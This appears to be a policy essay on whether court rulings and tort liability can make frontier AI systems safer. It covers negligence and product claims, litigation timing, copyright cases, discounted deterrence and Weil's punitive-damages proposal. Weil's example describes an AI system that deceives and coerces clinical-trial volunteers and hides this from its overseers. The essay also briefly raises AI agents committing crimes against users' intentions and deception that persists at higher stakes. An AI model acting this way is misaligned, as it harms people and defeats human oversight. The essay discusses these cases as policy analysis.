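# Court Rulings and the Speed of AI: Can Case Law Guide the Safety of Frontier Systems?

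## How a lawsuit becomes a legal rule

Courts deal with injuries after they happen. A person who has been harmed sues whoever they think caused it, and a judge or jury decides who is responsible and what they owe. Lawyers call this ex post adjudication. Ex ante regulation instead sets rules that a company must meet before or during an activity, whether or not any harm has occurred. Examples include a licence to operate or a safety standard that officials enforce through inspections.

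Both can apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, but the United States currently relies mostly on the courts. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls the regulation of how companies develop and release such models "anemic" and expects the ordinary law of injuries to govern the field until that changes. California and New York do, however, require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general.

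People disagree about whether lawsuits like these can make frontier models safer. Much of the disagreement is about time, because a final ruling may come years after the harm, when the developer has already replaced the model. But a lawsuit produces a lot before its final ruling, and most lawsuits never produce a legal rule.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law, the law of injuries, is largely state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of its basic principles case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Two kinds of tort claim matter most for AI.

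Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. Suppose a company's testers find that a chatbot's self-harm safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the company releases it anyway. A teenager talks to it for weeks, the safeguards fail, and he hurts himself. His parents would argue that a careful company would have fixed the fault before releasing the chatbot.

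Product liability makes a maker or seller legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. The plaintiff must prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* sets out California's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, the jury considers whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it weighs the design's benefits against its risks, including whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Suppose a companion chatbot is built to flatter users and keep them talking, and a user gradually becomes delusional after months of agreement from it. She would not need to show what the engineers knew. She could argue that ordinary consumers would not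 expect this from a chat app, or that a less flattering design would have been nearly as useful and much safer.

A negligence trial is about the company's conduct (what it tested, what it knew and why it released the chatbot), while a product liability trial is about the chatbot itself. The division is less clear in practice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that product liability mixes strict and negligence-like standards, and that the mix varies by state.

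It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a product. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. California trial judges have split over social media apps. One dismissed product claims against Meta and other platforms because a platform is not tangible. Another, in a case against Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. Plaintiffs' lawyers respond by pleading several theories at once. Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco, alleges negligence, negligent entrustment, negligent failure to warn, and strict product liability for both design defect and failure to warn.

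### From harm to appeal

The harm itself leaves no public record. The developer may hold the relevant conversation logs, and the victim may not know that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help.

The public record starts with the complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. In federal cases, anyone can read the complaint and virtually all related filings, apart from sealed material, through an online system called PACER, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. A complaint is one side's account and binds nobody, but it can be quite informative. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that sues technology companies, announced a complaint in October alleging that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew a 15-year-old into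 months of philosophical conversation that ended in his suicide. If that is accurate, OpenAI and every competitor who reads the complaint can learn of a failure that a filter for explicit requests might miss.

A federal defendant generally has 21 days to answer, but often files a motion to dismiss instead (California's version is called a demurrer). It may argue, for example, that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the complaint describes nothing the law can remedy. When considering the second argument, the judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true. The ruling is usually public and often explains the judge's reasoning, but it controls only that case. A developer can learn from it which legal theories are viable, but not whether its model was unsafe, because nobody has looked at the evidence yet.

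Discovery comes next, and it is probably the most informative stage for safety. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath in sessions called depositions. In an AI case, this could reveal internal test results, warnings from staff and the reasons for a release date. Most of this information stays private, because journalists have no right to attend depositions and the evidence the parties exchange enters the trial record only if someone introduces it. The plaintiff's lawyers may learn more about a model's failures than any rival developer knows.

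After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The judge grants it if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favors one side. This is the first ruling based on evidence, and a judge who explains it may indicate what testing or warning would have been enough. Like a dismissal, it is public and binds the parties.

Most cases end without a trial, many of them by settlement. A settlement is a contract that binds the people who sign it. It creates no precedent, and it often keeps the evidence and the terms, including any payment or promised changes, out of public view. According to U.S. Courts, parties who settle also give up their right to appeal, so their case won't take the legal question to a higher court. The first prominent chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended in a settlement. Ramakrishnan notes that the court refused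 to dismiss the case in 2025 and that the companies were reported in January 2026 to have agreed to settle.

At trial, the evidence comes out in open court. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that the jury generally decides whether the defendant is responsible and then how much it must pay, and that the plaintiff wins by showing that their account is more likely true than not. Jurors do not usually write down their reasons. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. A company could tell from that verdict that the jurors thought the care inadequate, but it would have to guess from the testimony which feature had persuaded them. A judge can also order a defendant to stop or change something, sometimes before trial through a preliminary injunction, and such an order is far more specific than a sum of money.

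The loser can usually appeal. Appeal judges look for legal errors by the trial court. They hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, and in the federal system they generally overturn factual findings only if they are "clearly erroneous". An appeal about an AI model therefore concerns the model as the trial record describes it. The judges usually publish an opinion giving their reasons. They may end the case or send it back to the trial court for more work.

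### Whom a ruling binds

A case begins to make law for other people only at the appeal stage. In the United States, a court must follow the decisions of the courts above it. Wayne (2025), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, explains that federal district courts, where federal trials take place, never bind any other court because they are at the bottom. The Supreme Court went further in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), saying that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case, as quoted by the legal research site Alexi. California has a similar rule for its own trial courts. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), the San Diego Superior Court quoted a 1997 appeal decision for the rule that "a written trial court ruling has no precedential value".

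People often use "precedent" more loosely. SCOCAblog says the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube "sets a significant precedent" for thousands of similar suits. The verdict may well change how much those suits settle for, and other judges may find the trial judge's reasoning persuasive, but no court has to follow either.

The United States also has many separate court systems. The Federal Depository Library Program notes that state courts handle the great majority of legal disputes, and each state's courts are independent of the others. A federal appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its region, but it cannot bind state courts. When a federal judge decides a tort case under Florida law, Florida's own courts remain free to disagree. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that are set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel, and nothing requires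 them to agree. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to diverge over liability when third parties misuse AI, because they have already diverged over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. A developer that sells one model nationwide could build for the strictest state, but it will not know which state that is until the appeals are over.

It thus takes more than one win to create settled precedent, a rule that appeal courts have fixed firmly enough for lower courts and companies to rely on. Someone has to refuse to settle, lose, and appeal on the right question, and the state's highest court may have to take the case. An appeal court normally follows its own past decisions, but it can overturn one for good reason. Wayne quotes the Supreme Court listing "developments since the decision was handed down" among the things it considers, and AI changes so fast that such developments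 could come up fairly often.

In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, judges decide cases by applying a code that the legislature has enacted. Lower courts there pay close attention to their highest courts, and a consistent line of decisions carries a lot of weight in practice, so Wayne oversimplifies in describing these courts as taking each case anew, without regard to earlier rulings. But a single judgment does not generally bind later courts the way an American appeal ruling does. A developer in those countries would look first to the code, and to court rulings mainly to see how judges apply it. Louisiana also has a civil-law system, so the division does not strictly follow national borders.

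### Incentives, information and safety signals

A lawsuit can affect a developer in two ways. Expecting to pay for harm puts pressure on the developer to take care, which is the incentive effect. The developer can also learn from the case what went wrong and what care the law requires, which is the information effect.

A lawsuit can give companies a reason to be careful without showing them how, and it can also do the reverse. A large confidential settlement gives the company that pays it, and any rival that hears of the sum, a strong reason to be careful, but outsiders learn almost nothing about what to do differently. If an appeals court ruled that developers must test their safeguards in long conversations, the whole industry would learn something, even if the damages were trivial. The incentive can also come earlier, even before anyone has sued, because it depends on what a company expects.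 Outsiders can start to learn what went wrong from a complaint, but they can't get an authoritative account of what the law requires until a judge writes one. Someone who thinks courts are too slow for AI and someone who thinks liability already works may be talking about different effects.

A good safety regulation provides information in advance, but officials have to anticipate the danger and keep the rule up to date. A court can consider an injury that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. The two systems also affect each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat breaking a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence, but following the rules does not, by default, protect a company from liability.

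We can judge complaints, verdicts, fines and incident reports as safety signals, meaning information or pressure that reaches a developer in time, and in enough detail, to make a system safer. A usable signal must meet three criteria.

A ruling has to arrive while the developer can still fix the model in use, or at least while the developer is still designing a successor that may share the fault.

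A lawsuit can guide AI developers only if they can learn from it what to change. They can learn this from a finding that a safeguard stopped working after two hours of conversation, but not from an order to pay $10 million. A complaint may include the same kind of detail years before a verdict, though without proof.

Case law also has to cover the dangers that matter. A damages suit normally needs an injured plaintiff, so an event that could have caused serious harm but did not will rarely lead to one. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that tort law is poorly suited to diffuse harms such as election interference, and that the threat of damages larger than everything a company owns does not deter it any further. State attorneys general may be able to sue over a somewhat wider range of dangers than injured individuals can. Their October suits against OpenAI mainly concern safety claims that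 the attorneys general say were unfounded, but the suits also raise the problem of AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions. Iowa has brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

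## The case that courts are too slow for AI

The first big wave of AI lawsuits concerned copyright rather than injuries, and it provides the longest record so far of American courts handling a new question about AI. The question, obvious soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, was whether a company may train a language model on other people's books and articles without permission. AI companies say this is fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier made something new out of the work and whether the copying hurts the market for the original. By the end of September 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether training a chatbot this way is fair use.

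Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that policymakers should not build AI regulation around courts that move at this pace. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. Some have stalled over which court should hear them, and in others the judge has put off the main legal question until after discovery. The best-known is *New York Times v. OpenAI*, which the newspaper filed in December 2023. By May 2026 its docket of filings and orders had more than 1,300 entries, and Wilf-Townsend thought the case was "nowhere near resolution" in the trial court.

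The case has moved somewhat faster since then. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that both sides argued for summary judgment in early September, and that Judge Sidney Stein may send all or part of the case to trial in 2027. Stein has also dismissed some claims. But *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November, almost three years after the Times sued, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. The losing side will probably appeal.

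### How delay can change the result

Wilf-Townsend's main complaint is that delay affects who wins.

When a company is sued over something that may be illegal, the case takes years. Unless the judge orders the company to stop in the meantime, it carries on and its competitors join in. Investors put in money and other businesses build the product into their work, commitments that lawyers call reliance interests. By the time the judge rules, a decision against the company would do far more damage than it would have done at the start. The judge might have to rule that way anyway if the law were clear, but many questions about AI are close enough that a judge could write a plausible opinion for either side, and few judges would choose the one that would wreck an industry.

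The industry has grown faster than the cases have progressed. Wilf-Townsend notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. In the first months of that year, the docket in the Times case went from entry 1,082, a letter about Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition.

Judges seldom admit to ruling for an industry because of its size, so direct evidence that they are reluctant to rule against a large one is hard to find, but examples of lawyers encouraging that reluctance are easier to find. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the Times case on September 1, supports OpenAI on fair use. It warns that legal rules that make AI much harder to develop would threaten national security and help foreign competitors. It cites developments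 that came after the Times sued: executive orders from January 2025 and June 2026 and, as a sign of what language models do for science, an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry.

Delay could therefore help OpenAI even if Stein feels no reluctance. Courts can legitimately consider public benefit when deciding fair use, and OpenAI has had almost three more years to provide it. But delay can also help publishers. The Department of Justice notes that some have signed licensing agreements with AI developers, and a plaintiff can cite those deals as evidence of a market that free copying undercuts. Wilf-Townsend concedes that nobody can tell in advance who gains from slow courts. He expects delay to hold AI back in health care, where companies unsure of their liability may avoid AI tools altogether.

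### Do the copyright rulings fit the argument?

Wilf-Townsend's main example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2024. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval in July 2026, and that authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 per book. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected to go out in late November.

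Wilf-Townsend points out that Alsup held Anthropic liable on a narrow theory of piracy and avoided finding that training itself was illegal. This is what we would expect if the reliance argument is right. Anthropic had to pay for how it obtained the books, but the ruling did not threaten how the industry trains its models.

Still, I would not put much weight on it.

A judge who ignored the industry's size could have ruled the same way, because downloading a pirated book and training on a purchased one are different acts. Alsup also ruled quickly, within about a year of the complaint. If the industry had already become too big to rule against by then, faster litigation would not solve the problem. The ruling was not lenient either, since the authors' lawyer called the settlement that followed the largest known copyright recovery in history.

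*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a somewhat better test, because the AI company made the argument outright and lost. Ross, a startup, built a legal search tool in 2015 and trained it on material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. On appeal to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling against the company "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross also called fair use in AI training "paramount" to national security. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

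But Ross had already gone out of business, so the judges could rule against it without disrupting anyone. They also stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that chatbot makers should take the reasoning seriously, but Stein sits in New York, outside the Third Circuit, and does not have to follow it.

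The Times case will be more revealing, since OpenAI's business depends on the outcome. If Wilf-Townsend is right, Stein will either rule for OpenAI or find a narrow way to rule against it. One narrow way would be to adopt the argument in a brief that, Rijo reports, the Wikimedia Foundation has asked to file. The brief accepts that training was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

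Reliance may matter less in injury cases. A ruling against a companion chatbot's flattery would require changes to one kind of product, without threatening every large language model as a ruling against training would. Juries, which decide many injury cases, may also worry less than judges about the effect on an industry. Wilf-Townsend mentions the verdicts against Meta and Google in California and New Mexico, which came long after social media had become part of daily life. The reliance argument probably applies best to safety questions about practices that many businesses depend on, such as letting AI agents act online without a person approving each step.

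### Old choices and inexpert jurors

A ruling against one AI developer may still give other developers little guidance on what to do now. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that litigation defines reasonable care only after someone has been hurt, and leaves the definition to judges and juries who are not experts. Following a point by Dean Ball, a fellow at the organization, Fathom imagines a juror deciding whether an AI company chose reasonable tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy. Fathom argues that AI will have changed so much by then that companies are unlikely to learn anything from the verdict about what reasonable care should be.

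Suppose a jury decides in 2030 that a company should have run a particular filter over its chatbot's replies in 2026. By 2030 the company may mainly sell agents that work alone for days, and the filter may be useless for them. But any developer could learn from a finding that the company released the chatbot after its own testers had warned of a serious fault. How well an old ruling applies to a new model depends a lot on how specific the ruling is. Ten years is also a pessimistic assumption, even compared with the Times case.

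*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) points out that courts have long dealt with complicated technologies such as drugs and aircraft. They rely partly on expert witnesses, who in those fields can usually compare what the company did with established engineering standards or a regulator's rules. Frontier AI has fewer of either, so two experts may disagree about what a careful company would have done, and the jury has little to help it choose between them. Fathom wants to keep reasonable care, which it thinks could work very well if experts kept the standard up to date and companies had clear ways to meet it.

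### Cost, and harm in the meantime

*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay from the free-market think tank R Street, estimates that lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar the tort system costs, which is a high estimate. This is a serious objection to lawsuits as a way of compensating victims. It matters less for safety, because a developer that expects to pay $10 million has the same reason to be careful whoever receives the money.

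R Street also raises objections that bear more directly on safety. Arbitration clauses and class action rules keep many claims out of court, so rulings cover only some of what goes wrong. When one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, a court may need years to work out who was at fault. Unlike large companies, small ones often cannot afford such long litigation.

R Street also expects developers to avoid anything that might get them sued, even products that would do more good than harm. This is in some tension with the claim that courts come too late to matter. If companies hold products back for fear of lawsuits, liability already affects them. But they don't know which precautions would protect them, so they may choose the ones that look best in court over the ones that prevent the most harm.

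Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, views courts more favorably and thinks existing law can already assign responsibility for most AI harms, but counts "the temporal failure of tort" among four remaining gaps. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide take years, and people keep using the chatbots in the meantime. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, from which Hilbert calculates that ChatGPT handles over two million such messages a week. At that rate, it would handle more than 300 million during a three-year lawsuit. The estimate does not show how often ChatGPT made anyone worse, but it gives an idea of how many vulnerable people a fault could reach before a verdict.

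### What the critics want instead

The critics agree that developers should know what the law expects before they release a model, but they disagree about who should decide.

Hilbert wants a specialist federal agency with a mission like the Food and Drug Administration's. Some high-risk systems would need its approval before release, while ordinary law would continue to cover most others. Hilbert notes that the government institutes that now test AI models cannot order a recall. R Street prefers industry-developed standards, voluntary certification, and disclosure requirements that increase with the risk. Courts would enforce those standards rather than invent their own.

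Wilf-Townsend describes several options for legislators. Agencies could write and enforce rules. Statutes could set bright-line rules, which are specific enough that a company can easily tell whether it has broken them, such as a ban on sexual role-play with minors. Courts could adopt faster procedures. Legislators could also create safe harbors, which protect a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Or they could rely on independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with the expertise to audit AI companies.

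Legislators could combine the last two. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes two versions of a safe harbor. In one, developers accept a central regulator, which could be a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers, and in return get immunity or firm limits on liability. In the other, companies or a standards body agree on best practices, and developers that follow them get protection. A startup that thought it had a better method could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance instead.

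Under a safe harbor with outside verification, a legislature might say what it wants to prevent, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, and a state official would license private verifiers. The verifiers would write detailed tests and update them as models change. A developer that wanted protection would give a verifier access to its model, fix the faults the verifier found, and agree to further checks after release. If someone later sued, the developer would show that it held a valid certificate at the time. The court would then decide whether the developer met the standard in force on that date, which is much easier than working out years later what a careful company would have done.

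The developer would learn about safety problems from the verifier, possibly before anyone was hurt. In the earlier example of safeguards that weaken in long conversations, a competent verifier might find the fault by running long conversations. If it didn't think to do so, a teenager might still be hurt, and the family's ability to sue would depend on the strength of the safe harbor. Full immunity would leave them with no claim. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would let them sue, but they would have to show that the company was careless despite its certificate, for instance because it hid test results from the verifier. The presumption is probably safer than immunity while verifiers are still learning what to test, since it keeps legal discovery possible when something unexpected happens. Hilbert would put the burden on the company instead. When an AI system causes a foreseeable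 kind of harm, the court would presume a defect until the company showed that it had taken adequate care.

A safe harbor also depends on the quality of its verifiers. If developers choose and pay them, a verifier may attract customers by being lenient, so someone has to check their work and be able to revoke their licenses. Ball worries about political interference with a central regulator. He thinks the best-practice version has a different weakness, because courts have tended to wear down limits on liability over time.

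### Statutes also go out of date

Dickinson and Frazier think legislators are more likely to err by acting too soon than by waiting too long. They call statutes "sticky" because businesses organize themselves around a law, other businesses profit from helping them comply, and the law survives even if it works badly. Their example is a California rule on flammable furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants into homes. They also criticize AI bills in California and New York that tied some duties to how much computing power a developer used in training. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but many more models will cross a fixed threshold as computing power grows.

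Dickinson and Frazier argue that courts can apply broad standards such as reasonable care to new technology without waiting for anyone to amend them, and that lawsuits uncover failures legislators could not have predicted. They accept that courts are slow, but argue that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in a mistake.

This is a good argument against detailed statutes, but a weaker one that courts can guide developers. The reasonable care standard stays current because it is general, but that generality also means a developer cannot tell what it requires until a court applies it. Fair use has the same drawback. Congress put it into the Copyright Act of 1976 in terms broad enough to cover language models, but the court in the Times case has not yet decided how it applies to them.

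If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, and sunrise clauses, under which it takes effect only once officials are able to enforce it. They would also require reviews of whether the law has worked. They doubt that many legislators will have the patience for these measures. Outside verifiers could avoid part of the problem, because they could revise a test in weeks. But the safe harbor itself would still depend on a statute. If that statute gave developers too much protection, they would have a strong incentive to lobby against changing it, and people injured by their models might have no way to sue until it changed.

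## The case that liability works before any judgment

A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it well before any judge rules. On this view, the date of a judgment matters less than how likely it is and how much it will cost. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) argues that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" has to shape what AI companies decide. Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation but accept part of this argument. They note that slow litigation can even strengthen the threat, since the prospect of a long lawsuit and a settlement can strongly affect companies.

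### Why a company would take care before anyone sues

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) starts with a company that can spend money to make harm less likely. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. Here x is the spending on care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of spending, and h is the size of the harm.

Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its own expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so the cheapest choice for the company is the best one for society. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could do $100 million of harm, and can choose among three levels of testing:

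| Testing | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $11 million |
| Thorough | $5 million | 4% | $4 million | $9 million |
| Exhaustive | $6.5 million | 3% | $3 million | $9.5 million |

A developer that is certain it would have to pay chooses thorough testing, although no court has ruled on anything.

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If everyone knows that courts require thorough testing, the developer again chooses it, because it then spends $5 million and owes nothing if harm occurs. But the court's job is much harder than under strict liability, because besides measuring the harm (and, outside this simple model, establishing who caused it), it has to work out how much care was best and how much the developer took. Strict liability lets a developer decide how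 much to test without waiting for a court to define reasonable care, which is probably the best argument for it in a field that changes quickly.

Shavell also shows that a negligence rule gives companies too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do. A developer that always tests thoroughly would owe nothing under negligence, even if it released ten models that each had a 4% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Under strict liability, each release would add $4 million to its expected damages.

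### How much delay weakens the incentive

The testing example ignores time. A simple formula adds it:

present deterrent = chance of being sued and losing × the lesser of damages and the firm's assets ÷ (1 + r)^T

The chance is the developer's own estimate, at the time of the decision, of how likely someone is to sue and win. Damages are what the court would order the developer to pay, and assets are what it would have available to pay them. T is the number of years until it pays. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the developer cares about a cost for each year it is delayed. At 10%, paying $110 next year is as bad as paying $100 today. The result is the most a developer interested only in money would spend now to remove the risk completely.

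Suppose a developer with ample assets sees a 20% chance of owing $100 million.

| Discount rate | Payment after one year | Payment after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.2 million | $12.4 million |
| 40% | $14.3 million | $3.7 million |

The extra four years of delay remove about a third of the deterrent at a 10% discount rate and about three quarters at 40%. A legislature that made victims twice as likely to win could offset about seven years of delay at the lower rate, but only about two at the higher one.

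Timing therefore matters little to a patient company unless its options are close in cost, but it matters more to an impatient one. In the testing example, a five-year delay at a 10% discount rate cuts the total cost of basic testing to $7.2 million and that of thorough testing to $7.5 million, so the developer would choose basic testing instead.

One reason an AI company might discount the future at 40% is that it is racing competitors. If a dollar spent on the next model this year is worth $1.40 to the company next year, every dollar spent on safety has to compete with that return. Trout (2025), who works for a company in the AI insurance business, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such competition leads developers to neglect rare catastrophes in particular. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so companies have a commercial reason to fix that, but they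 gain little from preventing a disaster that may never happen. Trout cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finishing them only after release.

Fear of insolvency has a similar effect, because a company that may not exist in five years has less reason to worry about damages due then. A company with an ordinary discount rate of 10% and a 21% chance of failing each year would discount future damages at about 40% a year. Managers who expect to leave within a few years may also discount heavily, even at a stable company.

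Interest on damages can offset the delay before a judgment, but only if it starts accruing before the judgment. If a court adds 10% a year from the date of the harm, a company with a 10% discount rate gains nothing by paying later, while a company with a 40% rate still gains a lot. In the $100 million example, the deterrent for that company, including interest, is about $15.7 million after one year and $6 million after five.

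The formula also leaves out costs that come before damages. A defendant pays its lawyers from the start, whether or not it wins, and may settle years before a trial for a sum based on what both sides expect a jury to do. If the theory is right, we should see developers changing their products while lawsuits are still pending.

### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Delay is not one of the four, but it worsens the second and third problems by giving a company time to run out of money and evidence time to disappear.

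One argument for liability for frontier AI is that developers understand their models better than officials do. Weil argues that regulators can make companies adopt established precautions but are poor at getting them to look for new ones. New precautions are needed because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A developer that had to pay whenever its model caused harm would have a reason to look for them.

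One weakness of liability is that the system is expensive to run. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that litigation costs at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, which is somewhat less than R Street's figure but still a lot.

Some harms will never lead to a successful lawsuit. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, which pushes OpenAI to release its next system too hastily. If OpenAI's system then hurt someone, the victim could not plausibly sue Meta.

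Companies' limited ability to pay is the most serious problem, because it matters most for the largest harms. If a company with $50 billion of assets risks causing $1 trillion of damage, the formula includes only the $50 billion.

Trout considered whether AI companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many startups would go bankrupt. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's annualized revenue has since grown from about $2 billion, according to Trout, to nearly $20 billion by the end of March 2026, according to Wilf-Townsend.

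Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Trout's intuition is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is not evidence, but it fits the formula, because extra assets do little to make a company more careful if it thinks a lawsuit is unlikely or heavily discounts the future.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident and that the law should directly constrain activities with major health or environmental hazards. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk, from a chatbot giving one person harmful advice to a model helping terrorists build a biological weapon. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers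 may avoid suit or be unable to pay. Weil accepts a combination, as do van der Merwe and colleagues, and they disagree mainly about which to rely on more.

### Weil's proposal

Weil wants to make developers strictly liable and then make them pay for some catastrophes that never happened.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably not be liable if someone broke through its safeguards and used the model for a massive scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous"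 activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil thinks courts should add frontier AI development to this category. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to expand the category and usually stop holding a manufacturer strictly liable in this way once it has sold the dangerous object.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of harms too big to pay for. Weil's answer is for courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. Weil calls these accidents near misses or warning shots, although people get hurt in them.

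In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the people and the AI system overseeing it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

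The companies responsible would thus pay for the risk while they still exist, because they could never pay if the catastrophe happened. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

But when the developer decides whether to deploy the system, it does not know that a warning shot will come first. The $2 billion award reflects the full risk only if such an accident and a successful lawsuit over it are certain. If the developer sees a 10% chance of both, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil recognizes that the scheme needs frequent warning shots. With 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten, the damages probably would not deter the most extreme risks.

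Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely. For instance, a company could train its system not to deceive trial volunteers but leave it just as likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests that damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk are correlated. That seems right in principle, but a jury would find the correlation very hard to estimate.

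The legal obstacles are considerable too. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation, whereas the punitive damages in the clinical trial example are 200 times larger. Weil replies that state courts have the power to change these rules, and that any regulator would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but without having seen how the system failed. This is a fair point about accuracy, but a developer has to decide before the failure, and it would have to guess what a future jury will think the odds were.

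Weil strongly supports liability but concedes that courts may be too slow to establish strict liability and the new punitive damages on their own. Weil therefore wants legislatures to enact both before cases arise, so that lawsuits would mostly apply rules developers already knew instead of creating them.

### Caution without guidance

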